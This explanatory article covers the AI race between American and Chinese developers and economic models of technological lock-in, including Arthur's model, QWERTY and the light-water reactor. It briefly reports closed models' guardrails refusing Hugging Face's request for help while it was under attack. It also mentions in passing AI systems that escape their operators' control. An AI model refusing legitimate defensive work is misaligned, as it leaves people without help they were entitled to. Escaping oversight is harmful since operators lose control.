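# International coordination on AI development paths, and the risk that a race entrenches a worse one

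## What an AI development path is, and who is competing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. People have tried several methods. Many early researchers wrote rules by hand, while today's leading developers have a program find patterns in enormous amounts of data. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, now compete to push the second method further, and their governments treat the result as a matter of national power.

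The competition affects how soon more powerful AI arrives. It may also affect which kind arrives, since money, chips and skilled people go to whichever method is ahead, and researchers have little chance to show that an unfunded method works. International coordination on AI development paths means states trying together to influence which kind of AI is developed.

### How today's systems are built

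The leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the network does, and they are set through training rather than written by programmers. In each training cycle, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. The cycle repeats an immense number of times. Most of the best models share one design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries. The transformer's "attention" mechanism picks out which parts of the input matter most to one another.

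Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the amount of calculation used "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same review's estimate. Post-training then refines the result. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Sometimes the reward depends on people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, it can depend on an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests.

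Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Producing more of it takes more compute when the model is used but gives better answers to hard problems. When such a model is connected to a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate, it becomes an agent, which can work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. By September 2026 the best closed models could complete tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours with a success rate of about half, according to an estimate from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

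The relative contribution of these stages changes over time. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. This implies that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onward, pre-training improved sharply again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little held-out data. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, OpenAI's main source of gains changed twice within about four years, while it continued to train large networks on large amounts of data.

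Building AI differently could mean a modest change or a drastic one. A modest change would keep the transformer but require, for example, that it reason in words people can read. A drastic change would redirect funding to systems whose rules people can inspect, or to many narrow tools instead of one general agent.

### Speed, direction and lock-in

A town that has outgrown its streets can spend a little or a lot on transport each year, and the amount largely determines how quickly travel improves. Choosing between wider roads and tram lines is a separate decision. Suppose the town chooses roads, and thirty years later the shops have moved out to the ring road, most households own a car, and local builders are used to working with asphalt. A tram line would then miss most of the places people want to go, even if a town built around trams would have been cheaper to run and easier for people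 who cannot drive.

A development path is a line of technical work along which a technology improves, made up of methods, hardware, skills and investment. Some writers call it a trajectory. In AI, the dominant path consists of large neural networks, the chips and data centres that run them, the engineers who know how to train them and the investors who expect a return.

Lock-in is a state in which each actor would lose more than it gained by switching to another path alone, even if all would gain by switching together. No household in the town benefits from selling its car while everyone else drives, and no shop benefits from moving back to the centre alone. If roads dominate because they suit the town better, that is not lock-in. Economists have formal models of how a small early advantage can grow into lock-in, but they disagree about how often this entrenches a worse technology.

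Here, a race is a competition in which each side values being first enough to accept risks or sacrifices it would otherwise refuse. A company that launches a month before its rival is racing if it cut its safety tests short to do so, but merely competing if it finished them. Racing and lock-in can occur separately. The town had no rival, and a company in a race might abandon the common method if it thought another was quicker. The worry arises when the other method is better but slower at first, because anyone who switches falls behind for a while, and in a race even a short delay is a serious disadvantage. Game theorists have modelled when that disadvantage should determine which method a developer chooses.

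Coordination means that actors decide what to do through a shared agreement, rule or standard, so that each can rely on the others. It can aim at speed, as when states cap the compute that anyone may use. It can also aim at direction, by jointly funding a neglected method or requiring every system to have some property. Coordination can affect one without the other. For example, a pause delays development but changes little else if everyone then resumes the same work.

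### What "inferior" can mean

An inferior path is one that would serve people worse than an available alternative if both were developed equally. Whether the present path is inferior is hard to test because development has been so unequal. Companies have announced more than $100 billion of spending on data centres for the present approach, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no rival method has had comparable funding. Comparing today's products therefore cannot show what the alternatives would have become. The funding gap does not prove that they would have been better either, since anyone can say that a failed idea lacked funds.

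A path can be worse in safety, if it leads to systems that more often cause accidents, help criminals or escape their operators' control. It can be worse in long-run performance, if it improves quickly now but stops at a lower level than another path would have reached. It can also be worse in distribution, if its benefits go to fewer people or countries. A path can be worse in one of these ways and better in another, because they depend on different features of a technology. For example, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins has few ways to run out of control because it is so narrow, but that also means it cannot do an accountant's or a programmer's work.

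Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone may download, are a less clear example. Releasing weights is only one part of a path, and it does better on some of the three standards than on others. It looks good on distribution, since in Mozilla's comparison the best open model came within three points of the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. But few of the people who may download Kimi K3, one such open model, can run it themselves, because its files take up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's own configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerator chips.

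The evidence on safety is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, argues that open-weight models lack sufficient guardrails against misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology. But when the AI platform Hugging Face was under attack and asked closed models for help, their guardrails blocked the request, so it used an open Chinese model instead. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports both points. Long-run performance may depend on money. Closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation report cited by Tom's Hardware. RedMonk's analysts doubt that start-ups that give their weights away have a secure income. If all developers moved to open weights, AI might be shared more widely, but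 there might be less money to improve it.

### Who is competing at the end of 2026

The leading developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the models perform about equally well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models tie, as Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

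The Chinese developers are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Fable 5.2 was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

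These figures depend on how recently the models were released. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The earlier cases don't show the gap closing steadily. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The research group Epoch AI gets an average of about four months for the year since January, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from a different kind of test. "Three or four months" is a fair summary, but laboratories may have stronger models that they keep private, as Raschka notes, and the comparison leaves out Chinese models with closed weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

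Measuring one developer's lag behind another in days only makes sense if both are on the same path. Chinese and American developers both build large general-purpose language models and compare them on the same tests, although the Chinese companies publish the weights of far more of their best models. Distillation, a common technique in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also gives companies that use it to catch up a strong reason to build what the leader built. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation spreads advanced abilities cheaply but cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to copy.

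The US and Chinese governments stand behind the companies. President Trump began his second term by withdrawing an order that required AI companies to report on safety, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). China aims for AI supremacy by 2030 and treats open-weight models as a means to it. According to the RedMonk analysis in @IT, the Chinese government supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

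Governments and companies do not always want the same thing. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling American models without permission. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive responded with an open letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including OpenAI and Google.

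### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people might steer the order of inventions predates this rivalry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that someone will probably evade a ban on a commercially valuable technology, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large plants, and that for some dangers even one violation is too many. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for instance, come before engineered diseases. In 2002 this was partly an argument for developing AI quickly, because Bostrom thought an early superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, could help against other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology.

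Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the order of arrival and described what it called the race dynamic. *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the argument. If several projects are close to building advanced AI and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. Collaboration would make progress safer and slower, and would probably divide the gains more fairly. Bostrom advised starting early, while nobody yet knows who will profit most from a bargain, but recognized that few people think the bargain important at that stage. In 2026 its importance is plain enough, but the leaders already know they are ahead.

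In a comment included in the same summary, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that "AI" is too broad a category for thinking about collaboration. Researchers can model their systems on ideal rationality, humans, animals or something else, and nothing in nature determines which goals the field pursues. He therefore argued that differential development should apply between kinds of AI. He also doubted that safety and capability always trade off, because systems that work with people often and over long periods might need both.

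By 2018, the language of racing had itself become a subject of study. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of an actual race and of the race narrative, including cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

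Later critics have gone further. *Against the new space race* links the rhetoric to pressure on governments to regulate less, and to a preference for short-term economic interests over longer-term social needs. Arbel and Tokson deny that the contest with China is a race, or that it is worth running. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes how the race narrative leads policymakers to read even precautionary measures as strategic moves. They could read a proposal to switch from a dangerous method to a safer one the same way, especially if it came from the country that was behind.

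## How an early lead can shut out a better technology

Suspicion between rivals can make it hard to change methods, but so can lock-in, which doesn't require rivals. In economists' models, lock-in comes from increasing returns, meaning that the more people use a technology, the better or cheaper it becomes for the next user. Whichever version happens to spread first then improves first, which gives later users a good reason to choose it.

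Returns can increase because engineers learn from machines in service. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once the first designs had spent time in the air. Returns can also increase when users benefit directly from one another. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to one railway if more of its neighbours use it. For many other goods, returns diminish. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites, so it shares the market with other sources of power.

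The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this contrast into a mathematical model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Increasing returns then seemed too rare to matter, and four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. It appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) and has since been cited more than 13,000 times.

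### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and must keep the one they choose. If nobody else had chosen yet, half of them, whom Arthur calls R-types, would prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, would prefer B. The two types arrive in random order. Each person knows how much they would benefit from either technology at the time they choose, and takes the one that benefits them more.

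Suppose each person values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of B |

If A has 15 adopters and B has 5, A is worth 9.5 to an S-type and B is worth 10.5, so the S-type chooses B. If A has 30 adopters and B has 5, A is worth 11 and B is still worth 10.5, so the S-type chooses A. However large the market, an S-type chooses A once A leads by more than 20 adopters, because 20 adoptions at 0.1 points each cancel the 2-point personal preference for B. Likewise, an R-type chooses B once B leads by more than 20.

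Until then, A's lead follows a random walk, rising by one whenever an R-type arrives and falling by one whenever an S-type does, with each equally likely. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, describes the two thresholds as absorbing barriers, meaning that once the lead reaches either one, it never comes back. From then on, everyone chooses the same technology, and every choice adds to its lead. With these numbers, it takes 441 adopters on average to reach a barrier, if people who are exactly indifferent choose the technology their type naturally prefers.

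The same people can therefore produce different results. Take 21 R-types and 21 S-types. If the R-types all come first, A leads by 21 when the first S-type arrives, and all 42 people end up with A. If the S-types all come first, all 42 end up with B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 21 adopters. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would eventually win, but not which one.

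Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but a small lead of 10 adopters raises A's chance to 74%.

So far neither technology is better. Now suppose that R-types prefer A more strongly, and value B at only 6 before any adoptions. Universal use of A would then give people more on average than universal use of B, since R-types lose 4 points by taking B while S-types lose only 2 by taking A. R-types also hold out for longer, until B leads by more than 40. That helps A, but it still wins with a probability of only 41 in 62. About one time in three, a chance run of S-types locks the market into the technology that serves people worse.

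These results depend on returns that keep increasing. As Arthur acknowledged, both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience run out and each technology's value levels off. The results also depend on adopters noticing small differences. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with 10,000 adopters. They then changed one assumption, so that adopters could not perceive a gap of less than 5% of the market and followed their own preference when the gap was that small. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. It also tended to disappear when adopters switched only for a gain of at least 5%. A market of people who are more stubborn or less informed than Arthur's adopters may therefore keep both technologies in use.

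### How the worse option can win without bad luck

In a second example, everyone has the same preferences, so the order of arrival cannot matter. Technology A gives each new adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.1*n* after *n* people have adopted it, and B gives 4 + 0.3*n*. A is better at first, but B improves three times as fast with use. After 30 adoptions each, both would give 13, and beyond that B would be better. After 100 adoptions each, B would give 34 and A only 20.

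If people consider only what they would get today, nobody adopts B. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same. Each adoption widens the gap, so the hundredth person has a stronger reason to choose A than the first did. Each person chooses correctly by their own standard, because A gives them more at the time.

A government that knows both formulas could pay people to take B until B can compete without help. The cost depends on when the government begins. The costs in the table are for a programme in which everyone takes the subsidised B and each person receives just enough to make up the difference.

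| Adopters A already has | What A pays the next adopter | Subsidised adoptions B needs | Total subsidy | Further adopters needed before B yields more in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 21 | 63 | more than 61 |
| 40 | 14 | 34 | about 172 | more than 101 |
| 100 | 20 | 54 | about 435 | more than 161 |

Once enough adoptions of B have been subsidised, the market passes a tipping point and later adopters choose B without a subsidy. If the programme stops before then, its effect doesn't last. For example, if A has 100 adopters and the money runs out after 50 adoptions of B, the next person values A at 20 and B at 19, and so chooses A.

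The last column shows that early adopters of B get less than they would have got from A, and that it takes many later adopters to make up for the loss. Switching to B can therefore be a mistake even if everyone should have started with it. If A already has 100 adopters and only 150 more people will ever need a machine, switching would leave those 150 worse off in total.

Arthur concluded that the timing of government intervention is decisive under increasing returns and matters little otherwise. Small subsidies to the losing technology have no effect, while large ones may shift the whole market to it and eliminate the former leader. A government that wants to keep both technologies alive, as with road and rail freight, therefore has very little room for error. It does best to intervene at the outset, when it knows least about which technology deserves help. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast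 the European Commission, which aimed for early standards in high-definition television and mobile telephones, with the American regulator, which waited for market forces to choose.

Arthur's example was the car. In the 1890s steam, electricity and petrol competed to power it. Between 1896 and 1898 one or two petrol designs appeared that were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds moved to petrol, and mass production then secured petrol's lead. Later engineering studies, including one for NASA in 1970, suggested that a fully developed steam car might have matched petrol or done better. Arthur rightly advised caution about such engineering claims, since nobody had actually spent seventy years improving the steam car.

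### An unlucky first trial

In Arthur's model, people know how good each technology is. In practice they often have to try a technology to find out, and the economist Robin Cowan showed that this can cause lock-in in a separate way. The mathematics comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler chooses among several machines with unknown odds. If the gambler spends a coin to learn about another machine, that coin can't be used on the one that looks best so far.

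Suppose a planner must choose a method for a long series of projects and values a success in each project 80% as much as a success in the one before. Method A is familiar and works 60% of the time. Method B is new and works either 80% or 30% of the time, and the planner thinks these rates are equally likely. Trying B once is sensible, because its 55% chance of success is only a little below A's and a success would be grounds for continuing with it.

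If the trial fails, the probability that B is the good kind drops from 50% to 22%, and its expected success rate drops to 41%. Trying B again would lower the next project's chance of success by 19 percentage points compared with using A. Even if that second trial showed for certain which kind B is, the expected gain on all later projects would be worth only about 18 points. The planner therefore does best to return to A, and because using A reveals nothing about B, the planner never has a reason to try B again. Yet even if B is the good kind, it had a one-in-five chance of failing its first trial. A more patient planner would give B more trials, but a long enough run of failures would still end them, and a good method can have such a run.

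Cowan's own model combines this with learning by use, so that each trial of a technology also improves it. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) puts the choice under central control and finds that this raises the expected value of the process. One technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. In Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, simulations support the conjectures that stronger learning effects make the market lock in sooner and make it more likely to lock in an inferior technology. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies the theory to the light-water reactor.

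The planner in this example controls everything. When several independent players can watch each other's trials, each would like to know whether B works but would prefer that somebody else test it. Together they may test B even less than a single planner would, and abandon it sooner.

### QWERTY and the three degrees of path dependence

Since 1985 there has been a dispute, mostly about typewriters, over whether any of this happens outside models. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged a keyboard, with a top row beginning QWERTY, so that the metal type bars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. In 1932 August Dvorak introduced another layout that was reportedly 35% faster, but hardly anyone adopted it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explained this as a failure of coordination: nobody trained on Dvorak keyboards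 because the machines were hard to find, and the machines were hard to find because nobody trained on them. David also repeated a claim that typists recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, challenged the history in 1990, arguing that it did not show a harmful lock-in. Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argues more generally that writers on the subject conflate three claims and use the obvious truth of the weaker ones to make the strongest sound plausible.

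First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. Someone who parts their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable, because someone knew or could have found out that another path was better, and there was a workable way to take it. People may also be making an avoidable error now if they fail to switch together when everyone would gain, even after counting all the costs of switching.

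Only third-degree path dependence gives a reason to blame or reform the process of choice. The planner whose trial of B failed made a second-degree error, and a wiser planner with the same evidence would have made it too. But Liebowitz and Margolis treat Cowan's *market* as a third-degree case in principle, because central control would have done better. They also describe a variant called hypothetical path dependence, in which someone claims that electric cars would be superior today if engineers had worked on them since 1900. Nobody can prove or refute this claim, for the same reason that nobody can settle whether an underfunded kind of AI would have been better.

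Liebowitz and Margolis think that third-degree cases are rare, because an avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. In the second example, with 100 adopters on the way, an owner of B, such as a patent holder, could pay the first 21 adopters 63 in all and then charge the remaining 79 for a technology that by then beats A. Those charges could total as much as 948, because A's payoff would still be only 10. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but B creates more value in total, 1,885 against 1,495, so its owner can afford to bid higher. Lock-in is therefore an avoidable error only if somebody knows that B is better and fails to make money from it, while the adopters know only their own immediate payoffs.

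Their evidence is the contest between two video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS, which is often cited as a victory for the worse one. Sony put Betamax on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS reached the United States in 1977. Its larger cassette held more tape, so it could record for four hours, against two for Betamax, and within months it was outselling its rival. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Tests by *Consumer Reports* did not support the belief that Betamax had the better picture. The magazine rated VHS higher in two tests, Betamax in one, and found no difference in a fourth. Betamax's early lead failed to hold off a product that buyers preferred, but the lead was only two years in a young market, and anyone could see the advantage of VHS in an advertisement.

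The argument about foresight also has a gap, because knowing that B is better does not help unless people also expect others to act on it. Suppose that 100 people know both formulas, and that what each receives depends on how many end up with the same technology. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if everyone takes B, nobody has a reason to switch. The same is true if everyone takes A, since each person then receives 20 and one who moved to B alone would get little more than 4. Arthur even found that rational expectations about what later adopters will do can make lock-in worse.

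### David's reply

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objects mainly to where the burden of proof is placed. Standard economic theory gives reasons to expect an efficient result only under certain conditions, and increasing returns violate them. David argues that once a researcher has shown that a market had increasing returns, there is no longer a presumption that the result was efficient, and anyone who believes it was should provide their own evidence.

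The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why, if another keyboard is so much better, an insurance company with 3,000 typists has not found it profitable to install it. David calls this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. A switch that benefits society as a whole may still be unprofitable for any single firm because of what all the others use.

David also thinks the sceptics measure the wrong thing. Comparing two keyboards on a modern computer leaves out a century of typing on manual machines and everything people spent on coping with the layout they had. At each point it may be cheaper to patch an old system than to replace it, so people keep patching and the costs accumulate. A topical example at the time was the "millennium bug", a fault in old software that stored years as two digits. David put the cost of repairing it at about $300 billion.

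Part of the reply is that several outcomes may be equally efficient and still distribute wealth quite differently, so it can matter a great deal which one comes about. Liebowitz and Margolis would class such cases as first-degree path dependence and give them little attention, but these cases should interest anyone who asks who benefits from a technology.

David seems right that increasing returns remove the reason to assume a good outcome, but they don't justify assuming a bad one. He concedes that measuring the loss would require simulating a history that never happened, and prefers to study the turning points at which several paths were open. That research is sensible, but it leaves the frequency of third-degree errors unknown.

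### When the chooser is a state

Both sides were arguing mainly about markets. The sceptics' reassurance that somebody will profit by leading everyone to the better technology holds only if an owner can charge later users, and nobody owns a method as general as training large neural networks. A country that funded the early, unrewarding years of a safer alternative could not charge other countries for the benefit, and many of the gains, such as fewer accidents abroad, would go to people who had never adopted it.

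A state also makes large, deliberate choices, which are quite unlike the chance order in which adopters arrive in Arthur's model. David still counts a history as path-dependent when one dominant actor made the decision, provided that actor gave little weight to the consequences that matter later. For example, an army might rationally choose a lorry engine because it starts in the cold, with little thought for civilian use, and that choice could determine what civilians drive for decades.

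However, the sceptics' demands apply fully to governments too. A state that backs the method with the best evidence behind it, and turns out to be wrong, has made a second-degree error, which better institutions might not have prevented. To show that a government should have intervened, Liebowitz and Margolis require a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of running it, and not just a description of a better world. They also warn that governments may be unable to fix what private action cannot.

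Several states can get into the situation that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves list as a possible third-degree case, where each prefers the present technology only because all the others use it. No world government exists to act as Cowan's planner, so the states would have to agree to switch together. By the sceptics' standard, the lock-in is an avoidable error only if the switch would be worth more than it costs to negotiate, pay for and enforce. Otherwise, keeping the present technology is the right decision, however unfortunate the path that led to it.

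### How lock-in ends

Dominant technologies can be displaced, as VHS was, but even a large improvement in a rival may not be enough. In another simulation, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar let technology A capture two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters. They then made B ten times as attractive to everyone, apart from its number of users, and A a tenth as attractive. The lock-in never broke, because the advantage of A's accumulated users still outweighed the improvement. Only a further tenfold change shifted the market, which then usually locked in on B.

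Removing the benefit of numbers worked better. When the people who naturally preferred B no longer gained from others using the same technology, they returned to B, and the two technologies came back into balance. A rule that makes rival products work together might have a similar effect, since users of the smaller one would no longer be cut off from users of the larger one. In a variant of the model where the benefit of numbers belonged to the technology instead of the user, halving that benefit for A immediately reversed the lock-in.

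*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) explains lock-in through two "selection environments", the market and the technology, each of which favours some developments and weeds out others. Engineers improve what buyers already want, and those improvements give buyers more reason to keep wanting it. The paper argues that this cycle continues as long as only these two forces operate. Breaking out requires a third force that follows different criteria, and the paper's leading example is political decision-making.

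They express this with curves. Let *x* stand for the state of the system. If two forces each act on it through a factor of (1 − *x*), the curve is a parabola with one lowest point, like a valley where a ball comes to rest. A third factor makes the curve cubic. If the three forces differ in strength, the curve has a hilltop as well as a valley, and a ball pushed over the hilltop rolls down the other side. If all three act in step, there is no hilltop, so a government that simply endorses what the market and the engineers already favour leaves the technology where it was.

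A second mathematical model, borrowed from chemistry and biology, describes how two tightly coupled processes separate. Something is produced at the same rate in two compartments, decays at a rate *a*, and moves between them at a rate *D*. The equations are set up so that whichever compartment has more draws still more from the other. Any difference between the two changes at the rate 2*D* − *a*, so while *D* is less than half of *a*, differences die away and the balance is stable. Above that level, even the smallest difference grows until one side has everything. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff use this to suggest that a dominant technology can undermine its own position by spreading, as new uses and markets weaken its tie to the conditions in which it won. The DVD displaced VHS after gaining a separate market in data storage.

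The mathematics here is looser than Arthur's. Neither set of equations has a term that measures politics, and neither can predict when a particular lock-in will break. They do show that two mutually reinforcing forces can be stable where three need not be. Nothing in them favours the better technology, so a political push could just as easily end in a worse one.

The practical advice does not depend on the curves, and it matches Arthur's on timing. In the first example, a lead of 21 adopters is enough for lock-in. That is 21% of a market of 100 people, but only about 0.2% of a market of 10,000, too little to notice. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude that lock-in is most likely early and easier to prevent once the market is large. A government that wants to keep two technologies alive should therefore act while the market is still small, by buying the one that seems to be losing. Airlines do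 something similar when they order from both Boeing and Airbus, and may accept a somewhat worse or more expensive aircraft to avoid depending on one maker.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff observe that technologies and political decision-making can lock each other in, just as technologies and markets do. A ministry that has paid for one method for twenty years employs people who understand that method and hears mostly from suppliers who sell it. When someone proposes an alternative, the government will ask these employees and suppliers for advice.

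## The light-water reactor, a technology chosen under Cold War pressure

The nuclear reactor is the best-documented case of competing governments committing to a technology. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which the industry calls light water. Cowan argues that light water won because the US Navy chose it for submarines and the US government then wanted civilian reactors quickly, which left other designs too far behind by the time they were ready for the market. The order of events is fairly clear, but it is much harder to show that a better reactor lost.

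### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Slow neutrons are best at splitting them, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Reactors also need a coolant to carry the heat away and make steam for a turbine.

Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both the coolant and the moderator, the material that slows neutrons. In a pressurised-water reactor the water stays liquid under high pressure, and in a boiling-water reactor it turns to steam in the core. Water is cheap, but its hydrogen absorbs more neutrons than an ideal moderator would, as Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* explains. The reactors therefore need enriched uranium, which contains up to a few per cent of the easily split isotope uranium-235.

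Heavy-water reactors use water whose hydrogen is deuterium, a heavier isotope that absorbs fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. But only about one part in 5,000 of natural water is heavy, and separating it takes a large plant. Gas-graphite reactors slow the neutrons with graphite and carry the heat away with a gas such as carbon dioxide. The first British and French ones also ran on natural uranium, which mattered because for years the United States owned the only large enrichment plants in the West.

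### From submarines to power stations

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wanted an engine that would let a submarine stay under water for long periods. He chose the light-water reactor before researchers had finished studying the alternatives, according to Cowan. The water also shielded the crew from radiation, as Rofer (2015) notes in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* The navy launched its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, in January 1954. The second, *Seawolf*, had a liquid-sodium reactor, which the navy replaced after a few years with a pressurised-water one.

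Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) did much of the naval work. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and the same two firms had built or begun eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. Rickover had chosen light water to meet the needs of the navy, which would pay a great deal for a compact engine. Light water might also have suited electricity companies, although they had plenty of room, wanted cheap power, and might build their reactors near cities.

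The United States was in a hurry because of the Soviet Union, which exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and would soon be able to help other countries build reactors. This was largely why President Eisenhower abandoned strict nuclear secrecy, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. American officials feared a Soviet propaganda victory, especially in the developing world. Eisenhower announced the change in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The Soviet Union was generating electricity from a small reactor at Obninsk by 1954, and Britain opened its much larger Calder Hall plant in 1956.

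The quickest option for the United States was to adapt a naval design. Rickover's team had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, which became the basis of the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, completed in late 1957. Neither Rickover nor the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had picked this reactor as the best way to generate electricity. The AEC had wanted to do more research first, but the government overrode it. Rickover would rather have kept working on the carrier, and proposed the power station as a fallback that would at least yield useful knowledge for a later ship.

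Nobody knew which reactor design was best. A 1954 review by Theodore Stern, cited by Cowan, estimated costs of 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for boiling water, 0.68 for pressurised water and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite design. Stern warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might lie within the margin of error. In 1955 engineers judged about 100 designs feasible, and by 1958 about 12 were left. Some narrowing was inevitable, since no country could afford to build a hundred kinds of power station, but it took only three years, and by the end Shippingport had been running for a year at most.

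Liebowitz and Margolis would call the choice an avoidable error only if someone could have known better. The AEC did not know better in 1953. It asked to wait, which could have let it learn more, but rivalry with the Soviet Union made waiting look risky.

### Euratom

Six West European states set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, under a 1957 treaty to develop nuclear power together. France already had a gas-graphite reactor and saw Euratom partly as a way to spread it across the continent, according to Cowan. But in 1958 Euratom agreed on a joint programme with the United States, and American subsidies covered only reactor types that the Americans had tested at home, which in practice favoured light water. CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, a collection of documents on Euratom, records that in May 1958 Max Kohnstamm, the head of Euratom's delegation, wrote to the AEC to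 ask which types would go into service in Europe.

*The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* describes how the State Department used Euratom to divert French and German resources into civilian nuclear power, while European governments wanted to relaunch integration. Reactor design was not the main concern for either side. The agreement may have served those purposes well, but it was also international coordination on a technology, and it strengthened the position of the light-water reactor, which the United States, the largest contributor, had already chosen for its submarines.

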